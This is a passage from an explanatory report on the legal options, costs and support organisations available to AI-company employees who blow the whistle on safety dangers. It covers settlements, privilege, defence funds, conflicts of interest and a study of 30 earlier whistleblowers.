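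Her lawyer also has reasons to settle. A $2.3 million settlement would earn the lawyer about $767,000. A trial would earn almost the same on average, but it would take much more work and put the expenses at risk. The decision is Priya's, and she should ask her lawyer to show her this calculation for her case. If she had no equity, the average fee from a trial would fall to $288,000 for work worth perhaps $1 million, and few private lawyers would take the case.

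These figures leave out the limits a settlement may put on what Priya can say. The company will normally ask her to keep the terms secret, and perhaps to stop talking about the danger she reported. California restricts secrecy about the facts in settlements of harassment and discrimination suits, but has no such rule for suits about dangerous models. She would still be free to report to government agencies. Someone who wants the public to know what happened may reasonably turn down a good offer. But if she rejects a formal offer and then wins less at trial, she may have to pay some of the costs the company incurred after making it.

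### How often whistleblowers win

No useful statistics on AI employees exist yet, and any count would omit private settlements and arbitrations. The best-known figures for a comparable law, Sarbanes-Oxley, are old. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the law's first three years and found that employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided, and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to the department's judges.

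Those figures would understate Priya's chances. They leave out settlements, and many of the stronger cases settle. Many of the employees lost for legal reasons that a lawyer can check in advance, such as a missed deadline or an employer the Act didn't cover. The cases also came long before Murray's, when some officials and courts asked employees to prove more than the Act required. But the figures are still a good reason to distrust a lawyer who calls a retaliation case easy.

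Even a strong case can take a long time. UBS fired Murray in 2012, and he won his jury verdict in 2017. In February 2025, a year after he won in the Supreme Court, the appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial again, this time because of how the trial judge had explained "contributing factor" to the jury.

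## Who provides the lawyers and who pays

Priya's shares would make her retaliation claim worth a private lawyer's time. Ines, the tester in the waterworks example, is harder to help. Suppose she still has her job, has lost no money, and wants a few weeks of careful advice before she reports a danger. If everything goes well, she will have no money to collect, so a lawyer who is paid a share of clients' winnings can't afford to take her on. A few nonprofits try to fill this gap, mostly with donors' money.

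### From a first question to a lawyer

An employee who isn't sure that she has seen anything wrong can start with AIWI. According to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, she sends a question through an anonymous, encrypted form, leaving out anything confidential, and AIWI passes back answers from independent experts. She might ask, for example, how alarming it is in general when a model explains attacks on industrial control systems. If the answers don't reassure her, AIWI will direct her to a group with lawyers and can introduce those lawyers to the same experts.

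What an employee tells AIWI isn't privileged. According to AIWI's *Contact Hub*, the conversation could come out in later legal proceedings, so people shouldn't describe their concern when they ask for a referral. Since OpenAI's firings of October 2026, an employee also has to consider how her company would view contact with any outside safety group. If she can't explain her question without describing her concern, she should go straight to a lawyer.

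Psst, a nonprofit founded in September 2024, runs an encrypted online deposit box called the Safe. When the Safe launched in January 2025, TIME reported that users could speak to a lawyer at once for free, or ask Psst's lawyers to wait until someone else raised a similar concern. Jones (2025) wrote in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst's staff matched people by hand and were developing an algorithm to do it.

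Matching makes sense in an industry where companies keep teams apart, because two employees may each know only part of what happened. A company also finds it harder to single out one source when several people speak. But Ines's model could ship before anyone else comes forward, and an employee who has already lost her job could miss the deadline to file a claim while she waits.

Psst tells users of the Safe that legal privilege protects them. That is probably right for those who tick the box asking for a lawyer, which they can do for free. It is less certain for those who only store a concern and wait, because the privilege protects people who are seeking legal advice.

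According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, Psst asks for details of the concern but no documents in a first message. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit with a legal defence fund for AI whistleblowers, asks for only a very general description, with nothing that might breach a duty of confidentiality.

### The organisations

| Organisation | Does it give legal advice? | Is contact privileged? | Whom it helps | Cost to the client |
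|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI | No, it refers people | No | Insiders at frontier AI companies | Free |
| Psst | Yes | Yes, with its lawyers | Current and former technology workers, worldwide | Free |
| The Signals Network | Yes, and it finds other lawyers | Only when the client seeks legal advice | People in technology, health care, finance, government and other fields, worldwide | Free |
| Whistleblower Aid | Yes | Yes, with its lawyers | Insiders in technology, government and national security | Free, except for a small share of any SEC award |
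| Government Accountability Project | Yes | Yes, with its lawyers | Government and corporate whistleblowers | Reduced rates, sometimes free |
| National Whistleblower Center | Mainly campaigns and refers people | Safest to assume not | Whistleblowers in any field | No fee for its public guides |
| LASST | Yes, and it pays other lawyers | Yes, with its lawyers | AI insiders with legal problems in the United States, and their supporters | Free |

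Attorney-client privilege is different from a promise of confidentiality. Granted AI, a directory of grants, repeats The Signals Network's explanation that the privilege covers clients' requests for legal advice and that everything else is confidential. A group that promises confidentiality will try to keep a client's information secret, but a court can usually order the group to disclose it. Clients should therefore ask whether they are talking to a lawyer and whether the conversation is for legal advice.

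The National Whistleblower Center has a page for finding an attorney and a campaign for Grassley's AI bill. California has a separate privilege for lawyer referral services that the State Bar has certified, so anyone using a referral service should ask whether it is certified.

Published caseload figures are incomplete. AIWI says the Government Accountability Project has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers in over 40 years, or up to about 200 a year. The Signals Network had about 40 cases in a recent year, a third of them (roughly 13) in technology. About half of Whistleblower Aid's cases involve technology, and its past clients include Frances Haugen of Facebook. In Britain, the charity Protect advises on about 3,000 cases a year from every kind of workplace. None of these groups appears to publish how many of its clients work for AI developers.

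Their budgets are small compared with the developers'. Psst listed start-up funding of one $400,000 grant and $16,000 from individuals. Together, these would cover less than half of the $1 million in legal fees for Priya's hypothetical trial, which helps explain why Psst relies on outside lawyers who work pro bono or for a share of the winnings. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Signals Network* lists grants including $600,000 over three years from 2026, or $200,000 a year. The Hewlett Foundation's *Whistleblower Aid* lists $100,000 for one year from June 2024. The Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center also raise money from the public.

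Jones reported that Psst's money came from individual donors and a private technology foundation. A client is entitled to ask whether any large donor has a stake in her employer or a rival, since the company's lawyers will probably ask the same question.

### What each way of paying leaves out

| Who pays | AI case it suits | AI case it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The client, by the hour | Reading an exit agreement | A contractor facing a long dispute |
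| The losing company, through a contingency fee | A fired employee with valuable equity | Anyone still employed, or with a small loss |
| The government, through an award | A false statement to investors or a public buyer | A danger that breaks no law |
| The lawyer or a nonprofit, pro bono | A warning with no money at stake | Anyone who applies when the lawyers are full |
| Donors, through a defence fund | Advice before a warning, or defence against a lawsuit | Anyone who got her information illegally |

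Most researchers can afford a lawyer's opinion on an exit agreement. But according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, and the case can cost far more if it goes to trial.

Award-based lawyers take a share of what the government pays a whistleblower. They handle SEC awards and cases under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over money it lost to fraud. California has its own version. Suppose the state agency in Ines's example relied on the sales director's false letter and paid $2 million for the model, and a court found that the agency had lost all of it. The state could recover three times its loss, or $6 million. If the attorney general took over the case, Ines would receive between 15 and 33 per cent, or $900,000 to $1.98 million. A lawyer who took a third of that would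 earn $300,000 to $660,000.

A good award-based lawyer would therefore examine the letter closely. The act also protects contractors from retaliation, so it could help Marcus, the red-teamer, if he reported the same fraud. But Ines would have to file the suit under seal and keep quiet about it while the state investigated. If the agency never bought the model, there would probably be no money to share.

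Without the letter, Ines has only a danger to report. If her lawyer spent 60 hours on the report at $500 an hour, the bill would be $30,000. A lawyer working for 40 per cent of any recovery, or a third of any whistleblower award, would earn nothing. Either Ines pays, the lawyer works for free, or a donor covers the bill.

LASST's fund was designed for cases like hers. According to AIWI's *LASST*, it can pay for advice before a disclosure as well as lawsuits, subpoenas and technical consultants. It accepts contractors, and whistleblowers don't have to prove financial need. It prefers to pay expenses after the client has incurred them, which is awkward for somebody without savings. It doesn't pay for living costs, security or counselling. The Signals Network can cover those, apart from long-term living costs, and decides on applications within a day or two, according to AIWI's *The Signals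 Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*.

LASST's fund may no longer be active. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, describes it as inactive. AIWI's guide to the funds, last updated in November 2025, lists it as open. Either listing could be wrong, so a client should email the fund before counting on it.

The funds say they won't support anyone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking. They have good reason, since a donor who paid for such a case might seem to be encouraging theft. But the rule excludes some of the people in the most legal trouble, and people who took a file often need a lawyer to determine whether doing so was illegal.

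### When the client and the funder want different things

A lawyer who represents several employees of one company must be prepared for their interests to conflict. Suppose Priya, a security engineer, and Dana, a product manager, hire the same lawyer. If the company defends itself by saying that Priya missed deadlines, Dana may turn out to be the person who complained about them. California's rules of professional conduct require the lawyer to explain such risks at the start and get each client's informed written consent. If the company offers $3 million to settle both cases, the lawyer must tell each woman what the other would receive before getting her written agreement to the deal.

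Clients who share a lawyer usually can't keep relevant secrets from each other, and if they later sue each other, neither can claim privilege over what they told the lawyer. If the conflict becomes serious, the lawyer may have to stop representing both. These rules also applied to Lessig's group of former OpenAI employees, and they matter whenever Psst groups two strangers with similar worries. Strangers know little about each other's motives, so separate lawyers who agree to cooperate may suit them better.

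California lets a third party pay a client's lawyer if the third party doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment, the lawyer keeps the client's information confidential, and the client gives informed written consent. The rules don't require that consent when the lawyer works for a nonprofit that provides legal services to the public, so a client of such a group may not learn who funds it without asking.

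The conditions can be hard to accept when the funder and the client want different outcomes. Suppose a defence fund has spent $150,000 on Priya's case because it wants a public trial about the unmonitored model. The company offers her $2.3 million if she stops talking about the danger, and she wants to accept. Her lawyer must tell her about the offer promptly and follow her decision, which the fund cannot veto.

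But a fund could refuse to pay for anything further while she was still deciding, and a client who can't afford the next stage has little choice. The fund might also want its $150,000 back. Her lawyer should therefore settle the terms before accepting any money. The grant agreement could commit the fund to paying up to a particular stage, bar it from receiving confidential information without her permission, and state how much, if anything, she owes when she settles.

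Outside funding can also give a client more freedom. If a fund pays the lawyer by the hour, the lawyer doesn't have a contingency lawyer's reasons to settle early, which helps a client who cares more about publicity than money.

The company may also want the lawyer to promise never to represent another of its employees, but California's rules forbid lawyers from agreeing to this. Few lawyers have experience in this field, so such a promise would harm the next whistleblower far more than it would help the current client.

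A lawyer's own cause can conflict with a client's interests even when there is no outside funder. LASST helped organise a coalition against OpenAI's original restructuring plan and helped write Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit. An OpenAI employee might share LASST's worries about safety but own units that would gain value from the restructuring. Psst's lawyers work alongside storytelling specialists, who take matched accounts to reporters they trust, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Less than two weeks after OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, Amber Scorah of Psst and Koch of AIWI co-wrote an article attacking the company's record. An employee who hopes to get her job back may not want her advisers' colleagues to attack her employer publicly.

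In the 2024 forum discussion *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, one would-be backer said they wanted to free former OpenAI staff from their agreements "so that we can use their information".

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether commitment to a cause can interfere with a lawyer's duty to a client. In NAACP v. Button (1963), the Supreme Court protected groups that bring lawsuits to advance a cause. In 1976 the law professor Derrick Bell, who had worked on school desegregation cases, argued that civil rights lawyers had kept pressing for integration when some of the Black families they represented would have preferred better schools. Both had a point. Few people would pay for Ines's 60 hours if they didn't care about AI safety, and most of the time they want the same thing she does. To find out whether their aims differ, the lawyer can ask Ines at the first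 meeting what she would want if nobody outside the company ever heard of her concern. If the lawyer's beliefs create a significant risk of weaker representation, Ines must consent in writing, and the lawyer must reasonably believe that he or she can still represent Ines properly.

### What thirty earlier whistleblowers wanted

Anyone designing legal help for whistleblowers needs to know why people speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers picked at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker read interviews and news reports on each case, usually for 90 minutes to three hours, and filled in 58 fields, giving a range where the record was unclear.

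At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten had a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. People have reason to exaggerate their own virtue, so Beri and Baker also looked at other people's accounts and at what colleagues who kept quiet stood to gain or lose.

The small role of money is weak evidence against rewards, since only four of the 30 used an official process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay a share of each sanction, perhaps more than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, because AI workers may be giving up very well-paid careers. They acknowledge that payment could crowd out moral motives, though experimental results are mixed. Their proposal has a bigger gap for someone like Ines. If the danger broke no rule, there would be no sanction to share, so an office that paid her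 legal bills would help her more.

Beri and Baker count only four whistleblowers who sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it. Beri and Baker warn that their count is probably too low, because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. They still recommend letting people report anonymously, through a lawyer or an online system.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 25 eventually went outside it. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Beri and Baker suggest an advice service that would tell people whether they had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. They base this on how distressed many whistleblowers seemed and how unclear AI rules can be, not on a comparison of people who had advice with people who didn't. Such a service could calm frightened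 employees, but its opinion wouldn't bind a court, and they would still need a lawyer whose only duty was to them.

The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker point out. It is very small, with only 30 whistleblowers, all of them well known and all with reports that had some success. Even if the lists represented all whistleblowers perfectly, four cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 31 per cent.

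The sample, which ends in 2020, also misses what is distinctive about AI developers. The typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees, and 43 per cent of the cases came from government. xAI had about 30 employees when Devin Kim joined, and in a company that small everybody can guess who complained. None of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample could have used SB 53, and few are likely to have held millions of dollars in shares that their employer could stop them from selling. The finding that people usually speak up for moral reasons is the most likely to apply to AI developers, because a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found much the same.

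### The work as a career

Most lawyers who represent whistleblowers and employees at AI developers begin in other legal work. In the United States they normally earn a three-year law degree, pass a state bar exam and a character check, and spend some years at a firm that represents employees. Others come from securities enforcement or commercial litigation. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST in 2024, had been a commercial litigator for more than 15 years. Employment law is the most useful training because nearly every client has signed a contract or fears losing a job. A lawyer who also knows securities law can spot claims that an employment specialist would miss.

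A lawyer who regularly advises employees of the large developers should be admitted in California. Lawyers admitted elsewhere can still file an SEC tip for a Californian client. They can also appear in a single California case if the court permits it and a local lawyer joins them. Eugene Volokh was the local lawyer on Lessig's brief. According to Psst's *About Us*, its legal director is admitted in California but based in Britain, and its staff attorney is admitted in New York and Washington, D.C.

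The lawyer needs to be able to read an evaluation report, compare it with a company's published safety framework and notice when a client is about to hand over something dangerous, but doesn't need to know how to train a model. AIWI acknowledges that most whistleblower groups have no AI experts of their own, so it offers to supply them. A lawyer who can follow the client's explanation without help will ask better questions and share the client's confidential information with fewer people.

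There are few jobs in this field. Psst had five employees in August 2025, not all of them lawyers. AIWI's undated recruitment page, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, lists no openings. Private firms that represent employees or pursue government awards offer more positions, but AI would be only part of the work. Nobody seems to have counted the lawyers who have handled several cases against AI developers, but there are probably a few dozen at most.

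It is hard to determine how much these lawyers earn. Psst advertised an unpaid, year-long legal fellowship for 2026–27, so applicants needed funding from a university, law firm or other institution. That favours people from wealthy law schools. The median American lawyer earned about $151,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and nonprofits tend to pay less. A lawyer working on contingency can earn several times the median from one good settlement, then nothing from the next two years of work.

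A young lawyer who starts at a large firm that advises AI developers would be better paid and would learn how company lawyers think, but the conflict rules on former clients could later keep her from taking many of the cases she wants. Because there are so few large developers, this could happen even if she had advised only two or three of them.
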